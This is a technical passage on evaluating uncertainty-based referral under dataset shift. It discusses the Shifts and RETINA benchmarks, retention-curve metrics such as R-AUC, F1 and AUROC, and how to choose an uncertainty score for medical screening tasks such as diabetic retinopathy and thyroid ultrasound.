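A clinic in India that adopts a network trained on American eye scans won't know in advance which of its patients' scans differ from the training data, so it needs an uncertainty score that works on all of them. Several benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 therefore combine test data that resemble the training data (matched data) with test data that do not (shifted data), and draw one curve for the combined set.

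### Why matched and shifted data share a curve

Researchers had usually tested robustness and uncertainty separately. They measured robustness by how much accuracy fell from matched to shifted data, and uncertainty by how well the uncertainty score separated shifted examples from matched ones. Malinin and colleagues argue that neither test is enough alone, because a model can be right about much of the shifted data and wrong about rare cases in the matched data. Referral based on a score that only detects shift would hand off the easy shifted cases and keep the hard matched ones.

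Separate curves for the two sets can also hide a failure. Suppose a network diagnoses ten American scans with one mistake and ten Indian scans with four. Within each country, every mistake has a higher uncertainty score than every correct diagnosis, so both curves are perfect. But every Indian scan has a lower uncertainty score than every American one. If a clinic refers the four most uncertain of the twenty scans, all four will be American and only one will have been misdiagnosed. The 16 remaining scans include four mistakes, so the error rate is 25%, the same as without referral. Failure AUROC is 1 in each country but 0.52 on the combined set.

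A combined curve can mislead in the other direction. If the score were random within each country but always higher for Indian scans, its expected failure AUROC would be 0.50 in each country and 0.70 on the combined set. The score would only identify the country where mistakes are more common, and a clinic with only Indian patients would gain nothing from it. It is therefore best to report the matched, shifted and combined curves.

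### The three tasks in Shifts

Malinin and colleagues built the Shifts benchmark (2021) mainly from the weather, translation and self-driving services of Yandex, a Russian technology company.

| Task | Matched data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature and type of precipitation | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snow and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
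| Translation from English to Russian | News and parliamentary text | Reddit posts with slang, profanity and poor spelling |
| Motion of nearby vehicles over the next five seconds | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with some rain or snow |

Models performed worse on the shifted data in every task. For example, an ensemble of ten models predicted the type of precipitation correctly for 68.2% of the matched cases and 46.7% of the shifted ones.

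In the combined test sets, shifted data makes up about half of the weather and translation examples but only about a fifth of the motion examples, judging by the published averages. R-AUC depends on this share, so a figure for one mixture does not predict the figure for another.

Random referral would be expected to give an R-AUC of half the overall error, so we can calculate each model's random baseline from the published results:

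| Task and model | Overall error | Random baseline | R-AUC | R-AUC ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, single model | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 0.99 |
| Temperature, ensemble of ten | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Precipitation, single model | 0.445 | 0.223 | 0.180 | 0.81 |
| Precipitation, ensemble of ten | 0.427 | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.77 |
| Translation, single model | 73.2 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 0.95 |
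| Translation, ensemble of three | 72.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 | 0.95 |

Temperature error is measured in squared degrees, precipitation error counts wrong predictions, and translation error is 100 minus a score for overlap with a human translation.

On the combined data, referring forecasts by a single temperature model's predicted variance did no better than referring them at random. A ten-member ensemble, whose uncertainty score also included the disagreement between members, had a 42% lower R-AUC. About a third of that improvement came from better forecasts, which lowered the R-AUC of random referral from 2.33 to 2.00. The rest came from better ranking of the forecasts for referral.

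For precipitation, R-AUC equals AUGRC, so the formula from the previous section gives a failure AUROC of about 0.67 for a single model and 0.70 for the ensemble.

### When R-AUC mostly measures accuracy

Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that R-AUC can be more sensitive to a model's accuracy than to the quality of its uncertainty estimates. This happens when most errors are about the same size, as in translation. If every translation is moderately wrong, the order in which a perfect expert corrects them has little effect on R-AUC.

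If translation errors were spread evenly between 60 and 85, random referral would give an area of 36.3, and a perfect ranking would lower it only to 34.2. The translation models' areas of 34.6 and 34.8 therefore don't show that their uncertainty scores were poor. To judge the scores, we would need the perfect-ranking area for the actual errors.

The translation ensemble's uncertainty score distinguished Reddit posts from news fairly well. A randomly drawn Reddit sentence had higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn news sentence about 80% of the time. In the motion task, the scores hardly distinguished familiar cities from unfamiliar ones, but referral cut the error much further below the random baseline than it did in translation. Detecting shift and choosing which predictions to correct are therefore different tasks.

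After referral has removed the largest systematic errors in a regression task such as temperature forecasting, the remaining error is mostly measurement noise. At low retention fractions, the curve therefore depends heavily on noise that no model could predict.

### A worse predictor with a better R-AUC

The motion task compared two ways of predicting where a vehicle will go. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a recurrent network to imitate recorded paths. The deep imitative model (DIM) uses a more flexible description of the probabilities of different paths. The main error measure is large when a model gives a low probability to the path that the vehicle actually took. With ensembles of five, the results on the combined test set were:

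| Model | Overall error | Random baseline | R-AUC | R-AUC ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 65.2 | 32.6 | 10.57 | 0.32 |
| DIM | 56.7 | 28.4 | 15.16 | 0.53 |

BC had the smaller R-AUC despite its larger overall error, so accuracy can't explain the result. Malinin and colleagues say this strongly suggests that BC had more informative uncertainty estimates.

The sizes of the errors could explain part of it, though. If a few very large errors make up most of BC's total, referring those cases removes most of the error, so a ranking of the same quality lowers BC's area more than DIM's. Comparing each model's area with the area it would have under a perfect ranking would help separate the two explanations.

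The advantage is smaller when error is measured as the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. BC has both a lower overall error (1.08 compared with 1.49) and a lower R-AUC (0.258 compared with 0.411). Dividing each area by its random baseline gives 0.48 for BC and 0.55 for the other, so BC still ranks its errors somewhat better.

The two models' curves must cross, because DIM has the lower error with no referral and BC has the lower area. Someone choosing between the models would also need to know where the curves cross. The benchmark's stated goal is to refer no more than 5% of cases, and neither the R-AUCs nor the overall errors show which model has the lower error at 5% referral.

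### Building an F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues added a second curve that depends more on the ranking:

1. Choose the largest error that still counts as acceptable, such as one degree for a temperature forecast. Each prediction is then either acceptable or unacceptable. With plain errors, "acceptable" means correct.
2. Keep the most certain predictions and calculate their precision, the share of kept predictions that are acceptable.
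3. Calculate the recall, the share of all acceptable predictions that are among the kept ones.
4. Combine the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
5. Repeat for every retention fraction and plot the results.

If a model has *a* acceptable predictions in total, and *h* of them are among the *k* predictions it keeps, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2h / (k + a)

F1 is high when the model keeps nearly all of its acceptable predictions and few others. A larger area under the curve is supposed to be better.

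Models A and B from the ten-scan example show how the curve behaves. Model A has seven correct diagnoses and model B has nine.

| Share kept | Model A: F1 | Model B: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average over all ten points | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Model A has the larger F1 area, although model B is at least as accurate on kept cases at every referral rate. A's area is larger partly because A ranks its mistakes better, but the F1 area also has a more basic flaw.

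### Why the F1 area can fall as accuracy rises

Traub and colleagues calculated the area for a model with a perfect ranking and found that it falls as accuracy rises above about 56%. With acc for accuracy, the area is

2 × acc × [1 + ln((1 + 1/acc) / 4)]

The same kind of calculation for a random ranking gives

2 × acc × [1 − acc × ln(1 + 1/acc)]

| Accuracy | F1 area, perfect ranking | F1 area, random ranking |
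|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 56% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A model that is always right gets about the same area as one that is wrong three times out of four but ranks its predictions perfectly.

The cause is recall. If a flawless model keeps half of its predictions, its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Each correct prediction that goes to the expert lowers recall, and a more accurate model has more correct predictions to refer. With a random ranking, the area under the curve still rises with accuracy, so the flaw only affects scores that rank reasonably well, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

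Shifts also reports F1 at 95% retention, which matches a goal of referring at most 5% of cases. This figure is easier to use, but very accurate models have the same problem on a smaller scale. A model with 5% errors that refers all of them scores 1.00, while a model with no errors scores 0.97 because the 5% of predictions it has to refer are all correct.

In the motion task, BC had an F1 area of 65.1% and DIM had 63.5%. Their F1 scores at 95% retention were also close, at 89.7% for BC and 88.9% for DIM. If the rankings were no worse than random, those scores imply that between 76% and 85% of each model's predictions were acceptable. In that range, a model can get a larger F1 area by making more mistakes, so the 1.6-point gap in area is weak evidence that BC had the better uncertainty score. F1 ignores how far an error exceeds the threshold, so BC's much larger lead on R-AUC may come mostly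 from a few very large errors.

### What Shifts 2.0 changed

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks, marking multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans and predicting how much power a cargo ship's engine needs. It kept R-AUC as the main joint measure of robustness and uncertainty.

The brain-scan task has only 33 training scans, much less data than the original tasks. These scans come from hospitals in France and the Netherlands, and the shifted scans come from Ljubljana and Lausanne. The models estimate uncertainty for each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The perfect expert therefore corrects individual voxels, while in the eye-screening pipeline a doctor takes over the whole image.

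One result resembles the comparison of BC and DIM. Averaging five passes of a network with dropout left on gave worse segmentations of the Ljubljana scans than a single pass (a score of 44.7% compared with 48.4%), but improved R-AUC from 8.8% to 6.8%. Malinin and colleagues attribute the improvement to measuring epistemic uncertainty. The experiment only partly supports this, because using five passes changed the predictions as well as the uncertainty score.

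Real ships rarely travel fast in severe weather, so a model for the ship task can learn that pattern and still do well on ordinary test data. The task's designers used a physics model to calculate the power needed in 2.5 million simulated cases, which cover common and rare combinations of conditions equally.

On these cases, an ensemble of neural networks had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1,427 kilowatts. An ensemble of models with a fixed mathematical form, made by the shipping-software company DeepSea, had an error of 1,204. The neural networks still had a slightly better (lower) R-AUC, 4.20 against 4.41. A ship operator who can't check any predictions should prefer DeepSea's models here, because their error without referral is lower.

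Malinin and colleagues also describe two limits of the benchmark. First, a model may do well by chance on a fixed set of shifts and then fail in use, so they put more trust in findings that hold across several tasks. Second, the benchmark does not test whether people can act on the uncertainty. For example, it is unclear how to show a doctor the uncertainty of every voxel without distracting them.

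### Country shift in the RETINA benchmark

RETINA, an eye-screening benchmark by Band and colleagues, compares six ways of training a network, each alone and in ensembles of three, and reports separate curves for matched, shifted and combined data. Its 2019 forerunner, by Filos and colleagues, compared only two variational inference methods and used a network with about a tenth as many parameters.

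The table shows how networks trained on American scans perform on the scans they keep after referring 0%, 50% or 70%. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent bell-shaped distribution. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the share of all mistakes that were in the referred half. Random referral would catch 50% on average.

| Method and scans | ROC area (%) | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes caught by referring half |
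|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, American | 91.4 → 95.3 → 97.4 | 90.9 → 97.4 → 98.1 | 86% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Indian | 94.0 → 87.4 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.1 → 88.2 | 55% |
| Single network, Indian | 92.2 → 80.1 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 87.6 → 85.4 | 55% |
| Deep ensemble, Indian | 94.2 → 91.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 92.4 → 90.1 | 70% |
| Mean-field variational inference, Indian | 91.4 → 93.8 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.1 → 92.7 | 75% |

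With half the Indian scans referred, all twelve methods were more accurate on the remaining scans than on the whole set, whereas random referral would leave expected accuracy unchanged. At 70% referral, only the single ordinary network was less accurate than with no referral. These results do not support Band and colleagues' conclusion, based on falling ROC areas, that referral "actively hurts" most models on these scans and that the models' uncertainty estimates are no better than random.

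Monte Carlo dropout improved only slightly on random referral. It misdiagnosed about 387 of the 2,929 Indian scans, and the most certain half of the scans contained about 174 of those mistakes, compared with 193 expected from random referral. On the American scans, the same method caught most of its mistakes. Uncertainty-based referral therefore did not increase the number of wrong diagnoses in India, but doctors would have re-read half of the scans for little more benefit than re-reading a random half.

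### Why the ROC area can fall while accuracy rises

The ROC area of the kept scans compares every kept diseased eye with every kept healthy one. Referral changes which eyes are in this comparison, and it may remove far more eyes from one class than from the other. Suppose a network diagnoses 200 scans as follows, with a cut-off at 0.5:

| True condition | Estimated probability of disease | Number of scans | Diagnosis |
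|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.95 | 90 | right |
| Diseased | 0.40 | 10 | wrong |
| Healthy | 0.01 | 30 | right |
| Healthy | 0.20 | 60 | right |
| Healthy | 0.97 | 10 | wrong |

Accuracy is 90% and the ROC area is 0.90. If the clinic refers the 70 most uncertain scans, those at 0.40 and 0.20, a doctor reviews every case of disease the model missed, and the number of wrong diagnoses issued without review falls from 20 to 10. Accuracy on the kept scans rises to 92.3%. But the ROC area falls to 0.75, because the ten false alarms now make up a quarter of the 40 remaining healthy eyes, instead of a tenth of 100.

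No diagnosis has become worse in this example. Accuracy gives every scan equal weight, but the ROC area gives the two classes equal weight, however few eyes of one class remain. Each remaining false alarm therefore has a larger effect on the ROC area as healthy eyes leave the kept set.

Something similar probably happened with the Indian scans. Srivastava and colleagues used the same two collections and found confident false alarms in their own networks. Band and colleagues also note that, at high referral rates, models start referring cases on which they are confident and correct. Counting the diseased and healthy eyes kept at each referral rate would show how much of the fall comes from this effect.

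They tested whether the mix of disease grades in the Indian collection was responsible by drawing 10,000 images from it, with repeats, so that the grades had the same proportions as in the American data. The ROC area without referral rose further. Referral worked slightly better than before, but still much worse than on American scans at high referral rates. The original mix of grades is therefore an unlikely explanation. The changing mix among the kept scans could still have had an effect, because they balanced the grades before referral.

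The falling ROC area is still a useful warning. It suggests that, among the eyes left without review, confident false alarms make up a growing share of the healthy eyes or confident misses make up a growing share of the diseased ones. A clinic would need to know which, because a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. Reporting sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that the network detects) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes that it correctly clears) at each referral rate would show which is happening.

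### When every test case is diseased

The severity-shift test uses 3,524 eyes with severe or proliferative disease (the most advanced grade), which the networks never saw in training. Because none of these eyes is healthy, the ROC area is undefined and accuracy equals sensitivity. A program that called every eye diseased would have 100% accuracy, so the test can't detect a network that raises too many false alarms.

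Band and colleagues found that most methods behaved reasonably here. With no referral, Monte Carlo dropout detected 86.4% of the severe cases. At 50% referral, it detected 99.5% of the severe cases it kept. For a single ordinary network, detection rose from 74.4% to 93.2%.

Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% at a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. Band and colleagues present this as a benefit of including epistemic uncertainty, but much of the difference could come from Monte Carlo dropout's higher accuracy. Even with perfect rankings, it would have to refer 13.6% of these scans to remove all its mistakes, and the ordinary network 25.6%. A deep ensemble also measures epistemic uncertainty, but its sensitivity at 50% referral was 89.8%, no better than the ordinary network's.

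### How the test mixture and tuning change the winner

The combined RETINA curve for country shift is computed from 42,670 American scans and 2,929 Indian ones, so only 6% of the data are shifted. On this mixture, an ensemble of Monte Carlo dropout networks had the best area under the accuracy curve, at 96.4%. A rank-1 ensemble, which uses probability distributions for only a small set of multipliers on its networks' weights, had 95.9%. When Band and colleagues repeated the Indian scans until they made up half of the set, the rank-1 ensemble led with 94.1%, compared with 92.0% for the dropout ensemble.

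The problem of scores differing between countries also occurs in the combined data. With Monte Carlo dropout, a randomly drawn Indian scan had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn American one only 37.6% of the time, even though the network was less accurate on the Indian scans. A clinic that used the same threshold for both groups would tend to refer a smaller share of the Indian scans than of the American ones.

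Tuning had an even larger effect. In the main experiments, Band and colleagues chose training settings using only American data. They then repeated this with a validation set that included labelled Indian scans. An ensemble based on radial variational inference had been the worst of the twelve methods on the Indian test scans, with an accuracy area of 80.8%. With the new settings it was the best, at 94.6%. The deep ensemble hardly changed, going from 91.0% to 90.7%.

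This comparison has a different purpose from Shifts, in which Malinin and colleagues assume developers do not know how the data will shift. A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own scans before using a network may reasonably prefer the second set of results. Researchers should report which kind of tuning they used, since the choice can move a method from last place to first.

The results also depend on how the images are prepared. Changing one smoothing setting raised the deep ensemble's ROC area on the Indian scans from 67.4% to 82.2% at 70% referral.

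The confidence score that works best on matched data may not work best after a shift. Traub and colleagues compared scores on lymph-node slides using AUGRC, where lower is better. On matched slides, the entropy of a DeepGamblers network tied for the best AUGRC at 0.003, while the highest class probability of an ordinary network had 0.008. On shifted slides, the AUGRC was 0.123 for the entropy score and 0.091 for the class-probability score. The ranking was more stable on CIFAR-100, where a DeepGamblers network with Monte Carlo dropout had the best AUGRC on matched pictures, corrupted pictures and pictures of unfamiliar subclasses.

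## Which uncertainty score should decide the referral?

An ensemble of networks can supply many uncertainty scores, such as the highest class probability, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information. Each ranks the scans somewhat differently, so the choice of score determines which scans the doctors re-read. If we knew the true probability of every class for every scan, we could choose a score from theory alone. A real network only estimates these probabilities, so researchers must also compare the scores on labelled cases.

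### The best ranking when the probabilities are right

If every mistake is equally bad, the best diagnosis is the most probable class, and the chance that it is wrong is

chance of error = 1 − highest class probability

Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on error and rejection, refers a case when its highest class probability falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and referrals. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a referral to a perfect expert costs d. If the model diagnoses the case itself, the expected cost equals its chance of error, so referral costs less when that chance exceeds d. If a doctor's reading costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the clinic should refer every scan whose highest class probability is below 0.8.

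For a given number of referrals, referring the scans with the highest chance of error leaves the fewest expected mistakes. Suppose a clinic keeps a scan with a 30% chance of error and refers one with a 10% chance. Referring the first scan instead of the second lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.2 without giving the doctors more work.

The rule also gives the slope of the curve that plots overall error against referral rate. If the scans at the threshold have a 30% chance of error, referring ten more of them removes about three mistakes. Chow used this relation to calculate the error rate from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. A clinic with correct probabilities could therefore draw the whole curve without labelled scans.

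### Matching the score to the loss

With two classes, the highest probability and the entropy rank cases in the same order, because both depend only on how far the probability of disease is from 0.5. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose a network sorts scans into healthy, moderate and severe, and its probabilities are correct. It gives scan X probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and scan Y probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

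| Loss on the kept cases | Matching score | Scan X | Scan Y | Refer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 1 − highest probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| Brier score | 1 − sum of squared probabilities | 0.50 | 0.56 | Y |
| Log loss | entropy, in bits | 1.00 | 1.37 | Y |

A clinic that counts wrong diagnoses should refer scan X first, since its diagnosis is wrong half the time. Entropy ranks Y first because Y's remaining probability is spread over two classes. That order would be right for a clinic that shows doctors the probabilities and scores those probabilities by log loss, because the entropy is the expected log loss.

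Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, state that for any loss, the expected area under the curve is lowest when the model keeps cases in order of expected loss, smallest first. Lei and colleagues' result about AURC and plain errors is a special case. In practice, this means choosing the loss first and then using the score that estimates each case's expected loss.

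To test the advice, Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on CoverType, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In the curves for all three losses, the matching score did best, with the widest gap for plain errors. On CIFAR-10 the scores hardly differed, which they attribute to a network's uncertainty usually involving only a few classes. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network fits this explanation, since it most often confused cats with dogs. Its rankings by highest probability and by entropy had a correlation of 1.000 to three decimals, and each score left eight mistakes among the 5,000 pictures it ranked most certain.

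The choice of score matters more when a task defines success differently. In the molecule study, the strict task requires the true molecule to be the first candidate, while the lenient one only requires it to be in the top 20. If the program gives 5% to each of 20 candidates, the highest probability is very low, but the true molecule is certain to be in the top 20. If it instead gives 30% to one candidate and spreads the rest evenly over 200 others, the highest probability is six times as large, but the top 20 contains the true molecule only 37% of the time.

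Jürgens and colleagues compared the scores on both tasks. The values below are relative AURCs for their ensemble of five simple networks, so lower is better.

| Score | True molecule first | True molecule in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest candidate probability | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Mutual information | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| Variation in the top candidates' ranks | 0.473 | 0.324 |
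| Distance from training spectra | 0.985 | 0.929 |

The fourth score measures how much the five networks disagree about the ranks of the candidates that count for the task (the first for the strict task, the top 20 for the lenient one). It did best on the lenient task and poorly on the strict one, while the highest probability did the reverse. By Hofman and colleagues' principle, the matching score for the lenient task would be one minus the total probability of the top 20 candidates.

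The uncertainty score also has to match the level of detail at which errors are measured. Uncertainty about a molecule's individual structural features was almost useless for finding wrong molecules, but it was informative when Jürgens and colleagues measured how well the program had predicted the features themselves.

Contrary to the theory, the table shows entropy doing slightly better than the highest probability on the strict task, where only plain errors count. With an ensemble of transformers, a more powerful type of network, the highest probability did better (0.356, against 0.365 for entropy). The theory applies to the true expected loss, which can only be estimated from a network's probabilities. Either of two reasonable scores can therefore come out slightly ahead, and only a test on labelled cases will show which is better for a particular model.

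### Total or epistemic uncertainty?

With an ensemble, we can also choose between total and epistemic uncertainty. In the first section's example, both networks gave scan A even odds but disagreed sharply about scan B, so only B had high mutual information.

If we have no reason to trust one network over the other, both diagnoses have the same chance of being wrong:

expected chance of error = average of (1 − each network's probability for the chosen class) = 1 − average probability for the chosen class

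Only the average matters, and it is 0.5 for both scans, so a clinic with a perfect expert should refer both early. If the clinic used mutual information, it would refer A last, and its own diagnosis of A would be no better than a coin toss. This is the argument for using total uncertainty, and Hofman and colleagues add that it makes the common practice of judging epistemic scores by rejection curves "somewhat questionable".

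There are two arguments for using epistemic uncertainty. First, the expert may also misread scan A because of its noise, so referring it gains little. This depends on how well the doctors read such scans. Second, the formula above relies on the ensemble's average probability, which may be badly wrong on an unfamiliar scan. Even a small disagreement between the networks might then be a better warning than an average that still looks confident. This can be tested by checking whether epistemic scores find more of the model's mistakes.

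In most comparisons so far, epistemic scores have done worse than total scores. Mutual information did worse than total entropy on both molecule tasks. Epistemic scores also did worse for models that predict a number instead of a class. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compared several estimates of each kind of uncertainty, averaged over multiple datasets. With log loss, the total scores were about 0.32, the aleatoric scores 0.33 to 0.36, and the epistemic scores about 0.40, on a rejection measure where lower is better.

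In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to tell benign from malignant thyroid nodules in 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of which showed malignant nodules. They split the images into five groups of 1,000 and tested each group with an ensemble trained on the other four. The failure AUROCs below are calculated from their AUGRCs and average accuracy of 88.8%.

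| Score | AURC | AUGRC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.0310 | 0.0230 | 0.83 |
| Variance of the five probabilities | 0.0362 | 0.0262 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 0.0304 | 0.76 |

Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information as their main score in advance because they wanted to test whether disagreement could identify unsafe predictions. It ranked last of the three scores they compared, and the bootstrap intervals for its differences from the other two confirmed this. With two classes, total entropy would have ranked the images exactly as the highest probability did, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty did worse than the total.

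Ranking predictions by a single network's highest probability gave an average AURC of 0.0324, much better than mutual information, which required five networks. Adding the other four networks improved the highest-probability result only to 0.0310.

Mutual information has a weakness that may explain why even the plain variance did better. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show that it approximately equals a sum over the classes, in which each class contributes the variance of its probability divided by twice its average. For two classes and an average probability p, this becomes

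mutual information ≈ variance / (2 × p × (1 − p))

The divisor shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a small disagreement near either end can produce more mutual information than a larger one near 0.5. Suppose two networks give a first scan probabilities of 0.90 and 1.00, and a second scan 0.40 and 0.60. The mutual information is 0.052 bits for the first and 0.029 bits for the second, so a clinic using this score would refer the first scan earlier. But the first scan's expected chance of error is 5%, compared with 50% for the second. Variance ranks the scans correctly, at 0.0025 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

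The choice of score made less difference once Sadib and colleagues used the score in a complete procedure. Their procedure first refers images with high uncertainty, then refers any remaining image with an intermediate probability of cancer. The second step works much like a threshold on the highest probability, whatever score the first step uses. With thresholds intended to let 80% of images through the first step, all three versions referred between 30% and 32% of images in total. The version using mutual information suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of malignant images, compared with 0.14% for the one using the highest probability, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

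### Finding mistakes and finding unfamiliar data

Epistemic scores do much better at a different task, recognizing data unlike the training data. Malinin and colleagues tested the scores on both tasks, using the weather forecasts in Shifts. An ensemble of ten models predicted which of nine cloud and precipitation classes would occur, and each score ranked the same predictions. The second column is the ROC area for telling shifted cases from matched ones.

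| Score | F1-retention area (%) | Detecting shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 57.9 | 66.8 |
| Mutual information | 57.0 | 83.4 |

The predictions are fixed here, so a larger F1 area means a better ranking, though the area can mislead when models differ in accuracy. The differences look small because the range of possible areas is narrow. At the ensemble's accuracy of 57.3%, a random ranking would have an area of about 48.3% and a perfect one about 71.5%. Ranking by the highest probability covered 43% of the distance from random to perfect, and ranking by mutual information covered 38%. The highest probability therefore had a modest advantage here, while mutual information had a large advantage in detecting shift.

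The temperature forecasts showed the same pattern. Total variance had the larger F1 area, at 52.4% compared with 49.8% for the variance between the models' forecasts, but it was worse at detecting shift, at 66.0% compared with 78.3%.

Even a perfect shift detector would be poor at detecting mistakes here. Given the ensemble's accuracies on matched and shifted cases, a score that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked cases at random within each would have a failure AUROC of only about 0.61. The highest probability had a failure AUROC of about 0.70 on the same forecasts, even though it was much worse at detecting shift.

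A clinic could use each scan's highest probability to decide whether to refer it, and treat a rise in mutual information as a warning that incoming scans no longer resemble the training data.

The word "epistemic" also covers several scores with different uses. Hofman and colleagues derived one from each loss, with mutual information coming from log loss. The score for plain errors measures the expected gain in the ensemble's accuracy from learning the true class probabilities. If two networks give a scan disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both diagnose disease, so this score is zero even though the probabilities differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), a later version of the work, points out that a good deal of uncertainty can remain when this score is zero.

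Mutual information was the best of these scores for detecting unfamiliar pictures. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished that dataset's test pictures from photographs of house numbers with a ROC area of 0.872 using mutual information and 0.776 using the plain-error version. But in active learning, where a program chooses which new examples people should label, the plain-error version led to the most accurate models, probably because it selects examples for which the networks predict different classes.

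In the thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues applied their ensemble and thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 66.8%. They had set the threshold on mutual information, an epistemic score, to let half of the original images through the first step. Only 20.5% of the new ones passed. The score clearly responded to the shift, but after the second step, 83.7% of the new images would have gone to radiologists.

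The automatic recommendations that remained were still unreliable. Of 94 images the system recommended for biopsy, 72 (76.6%) showed malignant nodules, although the threshold was meant to achieve 95%. Sadib and colleagues tried only the mutual-information procedure on these images, so the test doesn't show whether another score would have worked better.

Another way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to measure how far a picture's internal features are from those of typical pictures. Gogulapati took the 512 numbers that the CIFAR-10 network computes just before its final layer and measured their distance from the average for correctly classified pictures of the predicted class. Misclassified pictures were further away on average, but the failure AUROC was only 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the highest probability. Among the 5,000 pictures with the smallest distances, 48 were mistakes, six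 times as many as among the 5,000 ranked most certain by highest probability.

Gogulapati used only ordinary test pictures, so distance might still be more useful after a shift. But in the molecule study, the test molecules were structurally different from all the training molecules, and distance from the training spectra still ranked mistakes almost at random.

### When missed disease matters most

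The highest predicted probability is the right score when all errors count equally, but a clinic may care much more about missed disease than about false alarms. Toure and Stephens tested referral scores with this in mind. They pooled 39,970 eye photographs from three collections and sorted them into four grades of retinopathy, the two most severe of which required treatment. A Bayesian network made 30 predictions for each photograph, each with a different sample of its weights.

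Their score uses only the two severe grades. For each one, it computes the grade's contribution to the mutual information, which is the variance of the grade's probability divided by twice the mean probability. The score is the larger of the two contributions. It is high when the samples disagree about whether a severe grade is present, and disagreement about the two milder grades does not affect it.

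To evaluate it, they took the severe-grade photographs that the model kept and measured the share it had labelled mild or healthy. The first column averages this miss rate over all coverages.

| Score | Average miss rate | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, severe grades only | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Highest probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
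| Per-class score, severe grades only | 0.285 | 0.302 |

The highest probability did very badly as a referral score. Its average miss rate is well above its rate at 80% coverage, so the rate must have risen as the clinic referred more photographs. This can happen when the model's most certain predictions are mostly "healthy". Referral then removes the severe cases that the model identified correctly but with lower confidence, and a growing share of the severe cases that remain are ones it missed with high confidence.

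Dividing the variance by the average probability helps here, though it may have harmed mutual information on the thyroid images. The model gave the most severe grade an average probability of only about 0.06, and a probability that is always small can't vary much. The variance alone therefore tends to be low for the patients whose severe disease the model is missing. Dividing makes the same variance count about eight times as much at an average of 0.06 as at 0.5.

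These results do not show that epistemic uncertainty is necessary for catching missed disease. A clinic that counts only missed severe disease should rank each "healthy" or "mild" prediction by the total probability of the two severe grades, because the score should match the loss. None of the ten scores compared does this, so that simple probability might have done as well. The miss rate also ignores false alarms, so a clinic could bring it to zero by referring every "healthy" or "mild" prediction and keeping only the predictions of severe disease.

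Which score worked best also depended on how the researchers produced the multiple predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the per-class score's average miss rate was 0.419, hardly better than the 0.425 for mutual information. Another of Toure and Stephens's scores, which rises when the samples shift probability back and forth between a mild and a severe grade, had a rate of 0.197. That score also did best with an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223, although it did much worse with the original Bayesian network, at 0.416. A clinic that changes how it trains its model should therefore test its referral score again.

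### When the highest probability is hard to beat

The highest class probability has long been hard to beat as a score for detecting ordinary errors on familiar data. FD-Shifts, a 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, compared it with many specialized confidence scores on standard test images and several kinds of shifted images. It performed best overall, and no specialized score beat it consistently across kinds of failure.

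Later results are more mixed. In Traub and colleagues' tests, DeepGamblers scores kept their lead after a shift on CIFAR-100 but lost it on the lymph-node slides.

Combining scores doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Gogulapati used logistic regression to predict the chance of a mistake from the highest probability, the entropy and the distance score. The combined score had a failure AUROC of 0.881, worse than the highest probability alone. Leaving out the distance score raised the AUROC to 0.924.

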